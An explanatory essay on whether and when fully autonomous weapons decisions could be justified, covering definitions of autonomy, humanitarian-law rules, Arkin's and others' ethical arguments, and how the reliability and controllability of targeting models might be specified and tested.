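# When could fully autonomous military decisions be justified? Reliable models, ethical frameworks and oversight

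## What a fully autonomous decision in war is

A fully autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used these weapons for decades in narrow roles, such as shooting down missiles that approach a ship. Artificial intelligence could allow much wider use, and governments, armies, companies and philosophers disagree about whether any improvement in the technology could make that wider use acceptable.

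The disagreement became concrete on 26 February 2026, when Anthropic, the AI company that Dario Amodei runs, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) were not reliable enough, and that the guardrails such weapons need did not exist. But he also wrote that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to help make the models more reliable. His position leaves open the possibility that a later model, with the right safeguards, would be good enough. Whether it would be depends first on what exactly the machine would be deciding.

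### The definition and its neighbours

The most widely borrowed definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", where "engage" means attack. The word "further" matters because people have already bought the weapon, sent it somewhere and switched it on, but nobody has picked the particular thing it will hit.

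Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), drawing on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that such a weapon's sensors register features like heat, movement, shape or speed, which the system compares with a target profile that people defined beforehand. Because the system finds the specific target that fits this profile, the operator may not know precisely what the weapon will strike, or when, or where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

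An autonomous weapon does not have to be intelligent, and some contain no AI at all. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes a 2019 ICRC report that found no clear technical distinction between "automated" and "autonomous" weapons, so the terms cannot be reliably used to separate simple devices with one fixed response from more sophisticated ones. A weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets itself, whereas a drone with an autopilot may automate only the flying and leave every decision about force to its pilot. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) attributes some of the confusion about autonomy to an imagined further class of machine that weighs the merits of its actions as a moral agent would. The definition does not require that ability, which no existing machine has.

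A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human has selected. The U.S. Department of Defense allows such a weapon to track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and guide itself to the selected target. The operator may also select a group of targets, but it must be a particular group, such as a specific formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, and not a model of tank. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous when a commander sends it at a column of tanks on the coast road and autonomous when the commander sends it to look for any tank of a certain model in the valley.

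Decision-support systems operate earlier in the process, proposing or ranking targets for a human who decides whether to attack. The weapon used may be an ordinary bomb. A company that sells general-purpose models can easily overlook this category. A model in a data centre can do most of the work leading up to a strike while, as Transformer describes, a small vision program on the drone makes the last perceptual judgement.

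Much of the debate instead uses the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". A person is in the loop if they approve each attack, on the loop if they can only watch and stop it, and out of the loop if they do neither. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates in-the-loop weapons with what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, and on-the-loop weapons with what it calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

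The sources draw the line around autonomy differently. *Warfare* calls on-the-loop systems semi-autonomous. The Directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they can select and attack targets without anyone's approval, even if an operator could override them. Amodei refused to supply weapons that take humans "out of the loop entirely", a narrower category than the Directive's. An automatic gun with a supervisor and a stop button is therefore autonomous under the Directive but arguably outside Anthropic's refusal. *Warfare* discusses a similar case, a sentry gun that its commander can turn off, and classes it as out of the loop because once activated it selects and attacks targets on its own. It adds that the difference between on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems is generally one of degree. The Directive's usage has one clear advantage, which is that it separates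 selecting a target from being able to stop the attack, since a supervisor who does nothing has not selected anything.

### Four weapons

Once armed, a landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, without human intervention. If selecting a target means matching a sensor reading to a stored profile, the mine does that too, using a profile with a single feature, weight. The Directive excludes mines by listing them among the things to which it does not apply, but nothing in its definition excludes them. Mines therefore challenge the view that autonomy in weapons is new. They also challenge the view that autonomy is objectionable only in sophisticated machines, since mines are objectionable largely because they are so crude.

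The Phalanx gun on United States Navy ships tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires at them. *Warfare* classes it as an out-of-the-loop system, along with Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, because a person cannot monitor and react as well as the machine can. A crew may be able to switch it off, so on another reading it is on the loop. The Directive counts it as autonomous either way, but exempts supervised defences of this sort from the most senior review. Accepting the Phalanx means accepting autonomy within the limits of that exemption. The targets must be objects, never people, and guns of this sort must be used for local defence of a crewed platform or installation against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise.

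The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. Its users choose the area and the class of target, enemy radar emitters, and the Harpy selects which radar to destroy, so Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Its target profile is narrow and few civilians operate air-defence radars, so it is less likely to attack the wrong kind of target. But a radar signal carries no information about who is standing beside the antenna, so a weapon can recognise its target reliably and still lack the other information needed to decide whether to attack.

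The last case is the Bumblebee, an AI-equipped drone used in Ukraine. According to Transformer, once a human selects a target, the drone can carry out the rest of the attack by itself, including the final strike. This makes it semi-autonomous, even if the radio link fails on the way, because a human has already selected the target.

The Directive leaves open how specific a human's selection of a target has to be. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation relayed by Outlook India, operators had directed the drone to the station, and the drone had then used AI to pick an object there, probably propane tanks. A human selected the target if it was the station, but not if it was the propane tanks. Just Security raises a similar question about time. If a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a particular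 formation of tanks, and the formation scatters before they arrive, may the swarm search the area for tanks that seem to have belonged to it? The Directive does not settle this either, and as the search goes on, the commander's original choice determines less of what the drones do.

### Where the definitions part

One dispute is whether a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do or how it is used. The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do and semi-autonomous ones by what their users *intend* them to do, so one machine can fit both descriptions. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security concludes that the drone could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one,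 and that autonomy depends partly on the choice to permit it.

Diplomats have moved towards defining autonomous weapons by capability alone. In September 2026 the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that strike indiscriminately or cause excessive suffering, agreed on a non-binding characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. Before its adoption, the chair of the expert group said that the wording depends on what a system is capable of doing, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on design purpose or primary function. The chair's reading matches the Pentagon's on groups of targets. If people choose only a class of target and the system determines which members of it to attack, the system still falls within the characterisation. The two readings seem to differ on the Altius,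 because the chair's requires only the capability.

The chair's earlier draft covered systems that can "select and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that whether to add "identify" was among the most debated issues of a week of talks. The verb had been added by December 2025, as GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) shows, and it stayed in the agreed version, as rendered by the Greek outlet InfoCom in *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The text covers only weapons that can perform every listed function alone, so adding a function narrows the category. In Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, complained that states had diluted the text as a whole in the last hours.

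Definitions of autonomous weapons differ, so a government can truthfully deny using them under one definition while using weapons that count as autonomous under another.

### One attack, a campaign, a war

All of these definitions concern a single attack. Military decisions also include which kinds of target to strike over weeks or months, in what order, and what losses to accept, and, at a higher level, whether to start or escalate a war. A machine could in theory make any of these decisions. Automating the middle level is no longer entirely hypothetical. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and execute actions in several steps and offer courses of action to commanders at every echelon. Just Security notes that it is unclear how definitions based on the weapon apply to such systems.

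A convincing case for autonomy in single attacks would not necessarily justify autonomy in higher-level decisions, for at least three reasons.

A good record at the lowest level, such as firing a ship's gun at incoming missiles, does not show that a system can plan a campaign or decide whether to go to war, because those are different tasks. Engineers can run the gun against thousands of test missiles and count the misses. Campaigns are few, each differs from the last, and it may take years to learn whether a choice of targets was wise. Engineers have no comparable way to test the decision to go to war.

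The reasons for delegating also do not apply to decisions about running a campaign or starting a war. The best argument for the Phalanx is that a missile leaves no time for a human to deliberate, but very few decisions about a campaign have to be made in seconds. If a decision to start a war had to be made that quickly, it would be alarming and would not justify automating the decision.

Most importantly, the case for autonomy at the lower level depends on human decisions at the higher one. Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators, and otherwise to break off or seek further input. This presupposes a commander who has intentions. Limited discretion is tolerable partly because a person set its limits, so if a machine sets them too, the argument loses one of its premises.

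Conversely, horror at the idea of a computer starting a war is not a reason to oppose a gun that automatically shoots down missiles.

### The rules an attack has to meet

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons. Most of this debate concerns three of its rules.

*Distinction* is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Suppose two men are walking along a ridge with rifles on their backs, one a soldier on patrol and the other a herdsman guarding goats. An attacker is allowed to target only the soldier, but a sensor may register the same shape for both men.

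*Proportionality* is the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated. Suppose an army truck is parked beside an apartment block. The truck is a lawful target, but killing thirty residents to destroy a load of spare tyres would be excessive. If the truck carries rockets that its crew will fire at a town that evening, the judgement may be different. There is no agreed formula for weighing the harm to residents against the advantage of destroying the rockets. Whether an attack complies with the rule depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on how many civilians it actually kills.

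*Precautions* are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, including calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Suppose a drone is on its way to a bridge that an enemy convoy is crossing, and a school bus drives onto the bridge behind the convoy. If waiting two minutes would spare the bus, the attacker has to wait.

A weapon that always hits its target could still break all three rules, because a lawful attack requires more than accurate aim.

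Just war theory, the philosophical tradition from which much of this law descends, separates the conduct of a war from the decision to fight it. Its rules of conduct resemble the legal ones above. Its conditions for going to war include a just cause, a decision by a legitimate authority, and the exhaustion of reasonable alternatives. Michael Walzer defended the traditional view that the two sets are independent, so soldiers on either side are morally permitted to fight if they follow the rules of conduct. Revisionists such as Jeff McMahan argue instead that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause, even if they follow those rules, generally have no moral permission to kill enemy soldiers who are justly defending themselves.

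If the revisionists are right, a flawless weapon used in an unjust war kills wrongly nearly every time it fires, and no test of the weapon could reveal this. The traditional view leaves more room for justifying a machine's individual attacks. The quality of the weapon does not justify the war on either view.

### "Not yet" and "never"

A contingent objection is one that better technology or better institutions could remove. An in-principle objection would still apply to a weapon that never made mistakes, used by an army with excellent oversight. Amodei's objection is contingent because it concerned unreliable models and missing guardrails. Taken at face value, the objections of UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric are in-principle. InfoCom reports that Guterres called the autonomous targeting of people by machines a moral red line and that Spoljaric called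 such systems morally repugnant.

People and organisations often hold both kinds of objection at once. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. The first ban addresses a problem that engineers might fix. The second seems to be a matter of principle, but it would not cover the Phalanx. The objection about responsibility for unlawful killings is harder to classify. It is contingent if better laws could fairly assign the blame to a commander or a manufacturer, and a matter of principle if no assignment could ever be fair.

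A contingent objection is removable in theory, but it can still be strong, and it may stand for a century because nobody finds out how to remove it.

Those who say "not yet" usually ask for an ethical framework as well as a better model. An ethical framework can mean rules built into a machine to constrain its acts, such as software that withholds fire when a hospital is within the blast radius, or principles that bind the people and institutions that use the machine. The U.S. Department of Defense has five AI principles of the second kind, labelled responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The first principle requires personnel to exercise judgement and remain responsible for what they deploy, which nobody could build into a drone.

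The two kinds of framework fail differently. A built-in rule still applies when a commander is in a hurry, but it won't protect a hospital if the sensors miss it or if the programmers never thought of hospitals in tents. A person applying a principle can recognise that a tent is a hospital, but can also ignore the principle. Amodei's "guardrails" could be either kind. The difference matters a lot, because building in rules is an engineering problem, while getting people to follow principles depends on institutions that have to keep working under the pressure of war.

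Only contingent objections can yield preconditions. Someone who raises one holds that autonomy is wrong as long as some condition is missing, such as a certain error rate or a court that can hold a commander to account. Once that condition is met, the objection no longer applies. An in-principle objection doesn't depend on any such condition, so greater accuracy is irrelevant to someone who thinks that a machine must not choose which person dies.

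So anyone who offers a list of preconditions as *sufficient* has assumed that every in-principle objection fails, at least for the weapons and targets in question. That assumption may be correct, but it needs an argument, and Amodei's short statement does not contain one. Even meeting every precondition would not justify autonomy, because it would only remove reasons against it. A government that proposes to hand over the decision still needs to give a reason in favour.

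## The argument that machines could kill fewer innocent people

The best-known reason for handing the decision over is that machines might kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made this case in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, and condensed it in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). His argument has four steps:

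1. Soldiers commit wrongs in war because of fear, anger and the urge to protect themselves.
2. A machine need not have any of these.
3. A machine could therefore obey the law of war better than soldiers do.
4. If it does, using it is permissible, and perhaps obligatory.

Arkin argues that machines only have to break the law less often than people do, not be perfect, and he lists six reasons to think that they eventually will. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when its target is uncertain. It can carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, such as radar that sees through walls. It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement. It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can also combine information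 from many sources faster than a person can. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could watch them and report their crimes, which might make them commit fewer.

In 2010 Arkin concluded only that the goal was worth pursuing. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he went further and wrote that if robots can outperform soldiers, there may be a moral imperative to use them. He compared this to Human Rights Watch's position that armies fighting in cities ought to use precision-guided bombs, and he thought the organisation contradicted itself by also calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The organisation's two positions are probably consistent, because a person picks the target of a guided bomb, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own. But Arkin's underlying thought is hard to dismiss, because if an army knows that one of two weapons will kill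 fewer civilians and uses the other, it owes those civilians an explanation.

### What American troops in Iraq reported

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a report for the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The Army had been sending such teams to Iraq since 2003 to study the troops' mental health, and this was the first to ask about ethics. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between August and October 2006 and also held focus groups. The troops were not typical, because officials told the Associated Press that they had chosen the units exposed to the most combat (Jelinek, 2007, *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*).

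About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants, by needlessly damaging their property or by hitting or kicking them. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade. Just under 10% said their unit modified its rules of engagement, the orders that say when troops may use force, to accomplish the mission. Soldiers with high levels of anger or heavy combat experience were nearly twice as likely as others to have mistreated non-combatants.

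Troops were also reluctant to report each other. Arkin's figures imply that 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) give a lower figure for the soldiers, 44%, in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*.

Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, told journalists that good leadership had kept troops with such thoughts from acting on them (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). This is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who said they had mistreated non-combatants.

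The survey partly supports Arkin's first premise. People seldom falsely admit to misconduct, so the true rate of mistreatment was probably higher than 10%, even though the answers were anonymous. The link with anger is what Arkin would predict. However, the questions covered mistreatment "when it was not necessary", so each soldier had to judge what was necessary. Warner and colleagues explain that this somewhat subjective wording was meant to encourage honest answers.

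A more serious limitation is that the published results don't include how many troops had killed someone unlawfully, or how often troops who meant well shot the wrong person by mistake. A soldier who kicked a civilian or wouldn't report a killing has not necessarily killed anyone. So the survey can't show how many wrongful deaths human decisions cause, which Arkin needs to know for his comparison. His older evidence has a similar problem because it counts witnesses together with men who took part in murder. He cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which every man who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had either seen atrocities or committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants.

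Arkin concluded from this that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people, even trained ones, to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle. The results of Army ethics training in Iraq make that conclusion look too pessimistic. Between December 2007 and January 2008, officers there gave their own soldiers 60 to 90 minutes of training built around clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers of one brigade surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share who admitted needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant rose from 41.6% to 64.4%. Hitting and kicking also fell, from 6.1% to 3.3%, but that change was small enough to be chance.

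The study had no untrained control group, and soldiers whose officers had just told them what was expected may only have learned which answers to give. But if even part of the improvement was real, about an hour of discussion changed how soldiers behaved. A machine would then have to do better than properly trained soldiers, and Arkin's figures describe soldiers before this training existed.

### Sparing the soldiers

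In his 2010 article *Moral Predators*, Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School, gave a different reason for using unmanned weapons. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, someone who orders a subordinate to pursue a good goal must not expose the subordinate to lethal danger if a safer means would achieve the goal equally well, without injustice and without making the world worse. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a sergeant can, the commander should send the robot. In a passage quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014), Strawser treated drones as one more step in the long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe".

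Strawser's argument lowers the bar that Arkin set, which was that the machine must be better for civilians than the soldier is. If Strawser is right, a machine that is only as good for civilians already has something in its favour, because it keeps the soldier alive. Strawser does not suggest that protecting soldiers justifies killing more civilians. In a newspaper article quoted in First Things' *Drone Use Is (or at least can be) Moral*, he considers drones preferable on condition that they are more discriminate than weapons that are less precise and put their operators at greater risk.

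The principle applies only to good goals. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) points out that the duty to keep soldiers out of danger seems much less compelling if their orders serve an unjust objective. The principle was also written for remotely piloted aircraft. A drone pilot in Nevada is already safe from enemy fire, so replacing that pilot with software provides no additional physical protection.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) tries to extend the reasoning to autonomy by counting other kinds of risk. People who make life-and-death decisions can suffer psychological harm, and they can become guilty of something terrible, which is also bad for them. Weapons that reliably obeyed the laws of war would spare many young people both. This consideration is real but weaker than the original one. Sparing a remote pilot distress could be a reason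 to choose between two weapons that are equally safe for civilians, but it could hardly justify using one that kills more of them.

Strawser's original principle applies to autonomy when nobody can fly the drone remotely. If the enemy jams the radio link and the only alternative is a crewed aircraft, an autonomous weapon spares the crew the risk of being shot down.

### An acceptable rate of failure

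In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller agree with Arkin that autonomous weapons may be permissible but think he defended them on the wrong grounds. As they read him, the weapons are justified so long as fewer people die. Just war theory doesn't justify killing by adding up lives, because saving some people does not by itself make it right to kill others. Simpson and Müller look for a justification that could be given to each person the weapon endangers, and they start from engineering.

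Engineers might design a bridge to last a hundred years and carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses because someone drives a seven-ton truck onto it, the driver is to blame. If it collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the degree of reliability that a system must have its *tolerance level*. It depends on how valuable the system is, how much reliability costs, how bad a failure would be and who would suffer from it.

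A single failure by an autonomous weapon would show very little about whether the weapon is worse than it ought to be. The same is true of some other products, such as the malaria drug mefloquine. If one patient hallucinates after taking it, regulators still have to know how many patients took it and how many of them hallucinated. Simpson and Müller suggest that it could in principle be permissible to use a weapon that attacked, say, one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. Who, if anyone, would be to blame for that one death is a separate question, which is part of the debate about responsibility.

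The obvious reply is that people who cross a bridge choose to do so and benefit from it, whereas villagers in a war zone never agreed to live under an armed robot. Simpson and Müller answer this with examples adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose that 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some cause, so 40 are expected to die. One policy would reduce everyone's risk to 1 in a million, with 20 expected deaths. A second would reduce the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. The second policy would result in only 11 expected deaths (one among the 19 million and ten among the million), but it is objectionable because it endangers some people for the benefit of others.

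A third policy would remove the risk for half the population and reduce it to 1 in a million for the other half. The benefits are unequal, but everyone is safer, so nobody has been sacrificed. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could be like this policy. The soldiers who no longer have to fight gain the most, but enemy civilians also gain if the machines are less likely to kill them than soldiers would have been. Simpson and Müller compare those civilians to villagers below a new dam. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off if it makes them less likely to drown overall.

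The risk a weapon poses to civilians must therefore be both lower than the risk from an all-human force and as low as is technologically feasible. Simpson and Müller present these only as necessary conditions. They accept that other objections could still rule the weapons out, such as the objection that such powerful technology makes going to war too likely.

Simpson and Müller add to Arkin's argument a concern for how the risk is distributed. A machine might halve civilian deaths in a region but kill more herdsmen than soldiers would have, because it mistakes men like the one on the ridge, with a rifle on his back, for fighters. That would be an improvement on a simple count of lives. But by their reasoning it looks like the second policy, and the herdsmen could rightly complain.

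### Better than what?

Arkin compares the machine with human soldiers, and Simpson and Müller's first condition compares it with an all-human force. But armies have more than two options. The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how much depends on the comparison. Suppose that in every 1,000 attacks of a certain kind,

- unaided humans cause 40 wrongful deaths,
- humans with machine advice cause 15, and
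- the machine alone causes 20.

The machine causes half as many wrongful deaths as unaided humans, so it meets Arkin's condition. But an army that chose it over humans with machine advice would cause five more wrongful deaths per 1,000 attacks than it had to, so the improvement over unaided soldiers does not justify the choice. Simpson and Müller's second condition fits this case better. Taken literally, it is about building the robot as well as possible, but they base it on the principle that anyone who imposes a risk must take reasonable precautions, and keeping a person in the loop would be one.

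This matters because half of the advantages on Arkin's list don't require the machine to make the decision. A remote operator also has no need to shoot first in self-defence, better sensors can feed a human's screen, and an unarmed robot can report war crimes. Speed does require the machine to decide, because waiting for a human takes time. Freedom from anger and from scenario fulfilment also requires it, at least in part, because an enraged person can ignore excellent advice. Arkin also argues that people who kill from far away can pretend that they aren't killing human beings, so he might expect the number for humans with machine advice to be worse than 15. The number would also be worse if, in practice, the humans approved whatever the machine proposed without checking it.

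Suppose that the enemy jams communications during 100 of the 1,000 attacks, and that the three rates stay the same. In those 100 attacks, the army can no longer use a human with machine advice. It could send unaided humans, let the machine decide alone, or hold fire.

| What the army does (invented figures) | Wrongful deaths in 1,000 planned attacks |
|---|---|
| Machine alone in every attack | 20 |
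| Advised humans; unaided humans when jammed | 17.5 |
| Advised humans; machine alone when jammed | 15.5 |
| Advised humans; no attack when jammed | 13.5 |

When the link is jammed, the machine has a better record than unaided humans, the only other way to attack. Strawser's principle is another reason to use it, since unaided humans may have to go within range of enemy guns. But letting the machine decide in every attack is the worst policy in the table, even worse than going back to unaided humans whenever the link fails. On these numbers, the possibility of jamming justifies autonomy only when the link fails.

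Holding fire gives the lowest number because the table counts only deaths the army causes. Whether it is the right choice depends on what the attacks were for. If the targets were rocket launchers about to fire at a town, holding fire could lead to more innocent deaths than it prevents. But the army should wait for the link to come back if the targets would still be there tomorrow.

Whether the lack of a better option can justify autonomy also depends on why that option is missing. Enemy jamming is at least partly outside an army's control. But an army that never paid for jam-resistant radios, or that dismissed its human operators to save money, removed the option itself and can't use its absence as a justification.

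The table shows deaths per planned attack. If autonomy led the army to attack more often, total deaths could rise even if the rate fell.

### Is the average soldier a high enough standard?

Some critics object that if soldiers behave as badly as Arkin says, doing better than them is far too low a standard. A court would not acquit a soldier of murder just because others in the brigade had murdered more people.

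Arkin reasonably answers that existing law already forbids anyone to use these weapons until they have been shown to achieve adequate distinction and proportionality, so outperforming soldiers is a standard they would have to meet in addition to the legal requirements. If an attack will happen either way, nearby civilians are better off with whichever attacker makes fewer mistakes, even if neither performs well.

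That answer works only if the machine is compared with the people it would replace. An army-wide average obscures large differences between units, and the troops in the 2006 survey came from the hardest fighting. A machine that did better than exhausted infantry late in a long deployment might do worse than a well-rested crew with a lawyer present, and replacing that crew with the machine would then put civilians in more danger.

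### Emotions that prevent wrongs

Besides fear and anger, soldiers feel pity, shame and disgust, which can keep them from doing something terrible. A machine without emotions would lack these too. Warner and colleagues found some evidence of such restraint. Before the training, 34 of the 397 soldiers said they had witnessed a comrade mistreating a non-combatant, and 20 said they had stopped a comrade from doing so.

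Arkin also cites, for a different purpose, S. L. A. Marshall's interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War. Marshall reported that only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned how he arrived at the 15% figure. If it is even roughly right, many soldiers spared people whom the law allowed them to kill. A machine that followed the law exactly would spare none of them, and these deaths would not count against it in Arkin's comparison, because killing an enemy combatant is not a violation.

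Arkin replies that robots don't need all of a human being's moral faculties to break the law less often than humans do. To the saying that war is an inherently human endeavour, he answers that atrocities are then inherently human too. He could be right that robots would commit fewer wrongs. If anger causes a hundred wrongs for every ten that pity prevents, removing both emotions reduces the total.

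But the count leaves out wrongs committed under orders. Arkin lists a dozen reasons why people kill civilians in war, and says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. Several of his examples, such as killing civilians to help win the war or to force a population into submission, are often policies that leaders adopt, and a robot could carry them out by obeying orders, without hating anyone. Soldiers sometimes refuse such orders, but Arkin acknowledges that armies may be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse. His design for an "ethical governor", software that would withhold unlawful fire, addresses whether engineers could build refusal in.

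### A prediction about machines

Arkin's second premise, that a machine need not feel fear or anger, is plainly true. But landmines also lack these emotions, and they have killed a great many civilians. Lacking the emotions that make soldiers commit wrongs does not enable a machine to tell who is a civilian. The third premise depends on machines having that ability, which in 2010 was still a prediction.

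Arkin himself called his laboratory's work very preliminary, wrote that it was too early to tell whether it would succeed, and listed distinguishing combatants from non-combatants among the remaining "daunting problems". His 2013 essay describes a prototype that had been tested only in simulation. He replies to sceptics that he sees no fundamental scientific barrier, and that asserting something is impossible does not prove it, as submarines and supersonic aircraft show. This is a fair answer to anyone who says the work can never succeed, but it gives no reason to expect success by a particular date or for a particular kind of war. Simpson and Müller call it a deep and difficult question whether the machines would be safer for civilians than soldiers are, and note that the computer scientist Noel Sharkey expects the opposite of what Arkin does.

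Scholars agree more about where machines might succeed first. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, grants in *Robots and respect* that the practical criticisms he reviews don't show that every use would be unethical, since a weapon might be confined to certain roles and kinds of target. But he thinks using them against insurgents or infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. Simpson and Müller mention air-to-air combat, underwater warfare, space and nearly uninhabited land, and they also thought robots would soon be able to recognise armoured vehicles by their heat and shape. Arkin wants robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow situations, and he supported a moratorium on deploying them until they meet international standards. He had in mind wars between states, not the counterinsurgency campaigns of the day, and he expected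 this use to take considerable time and effort to achieve.

This leaves a gap in his argument. His main evidence of human failings comes from counterinsurgency in Iraq, where troops who had lost friends dealt with civilians every day and often couldn't tell them from the enemy. A machine that can't get angry would do the most good in that setting, but civilians are also hardest to distinguish there. Angry soldiers have few civilians to mistreat far out at sea or high in the air, so even a machine that performed perfectly in those places would save far fewer.

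## How reliable a model would have to be, and how that could be shown

Tests could settle whether Arkin's prediction has come true, and whether Amodei's complaint about unreliable models still holds, if there were a figure for how reliable a model has to be. Arkin's standard is relative to soldiers, whose error rate nobody has measured, and Amodei's statement gives no figure.

People usually call this kind of reliability maturity. A model is mature to the extent that testing and use have shown that it is fit for a stated task in stated conditions. No model is therefore mature in general. For example, evidence that a navy's software can recognise incoming missiles does not show whether the same software can recognise a sniper.

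### Four properties

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt has four properties by design:

- *Reliability* is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- *Robustness* is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.
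- *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed.

These properties are easy to confuse, but a system can have each one without the next. For example, a program that recognises enemy tanks almost perfectly in the desert daylight its developers built it for is reliable, but it is not robust if it mistakes snow-covered tractors for tanks in its first winter.

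A radar-hunting drone that works equally well in snow, heat and heavy jamming is robust. But if its makers fixed its target profile at the factory, it is not steerable, because a commander cannot make it spare the radar at a civilian airport. Another drone might be steerable because it accepts such instructions in fine detail before take-off. If it carries no radio, however, it is not controllable, because nobody can watch what it does or call it back.

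A drone can also be controllable but very unreliable. It may stream everything it sees to an operator who can abort its attacks, and still pick the wrong target one time in three. An operator who has to abort that often will sometimes do it too late.

The case for autonomy is strongest when the enemy has jammed the radio link, but controllability is then hard to achieve because nobody can monitor or correct a drone that the jamming has cut off. An army could still ground the rest of the fleet after the first bad attack. That may count as corrective action, since the definition of controllability sets no time limit, but it would not help the people the first drone attacked.

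The definitions also contain no numbers. They use the phrases "as required" and "a level of performance" without specifying the requirement or the level. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, calls the standard precise in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, but adds that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". The memorandum gave agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods, which must first define what to count.

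### What 99% accuracy means in a crowd

Suppose a drone watches a district of 1,000 people, 50 of them combatants. Its classifier, the program that sorts people into combatants and civilians, is right 99% of the time about each group. On average, it would flag 49.5 of the 50 combatants and wrongly flag 9.5 of the 950 civilians as combatants. If the drone attacked all 59 people flagged, about 16% of them would be civilians, even though the classifier is 99% accurate.

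With only 10 combatants in the district, the same classifier flags 9.9 combatants and 9.9 civilians, so half of the people it flags are civilians. Its error rates are unchanged, but there are more civilians it could wrongly flag for every combatant it finds.

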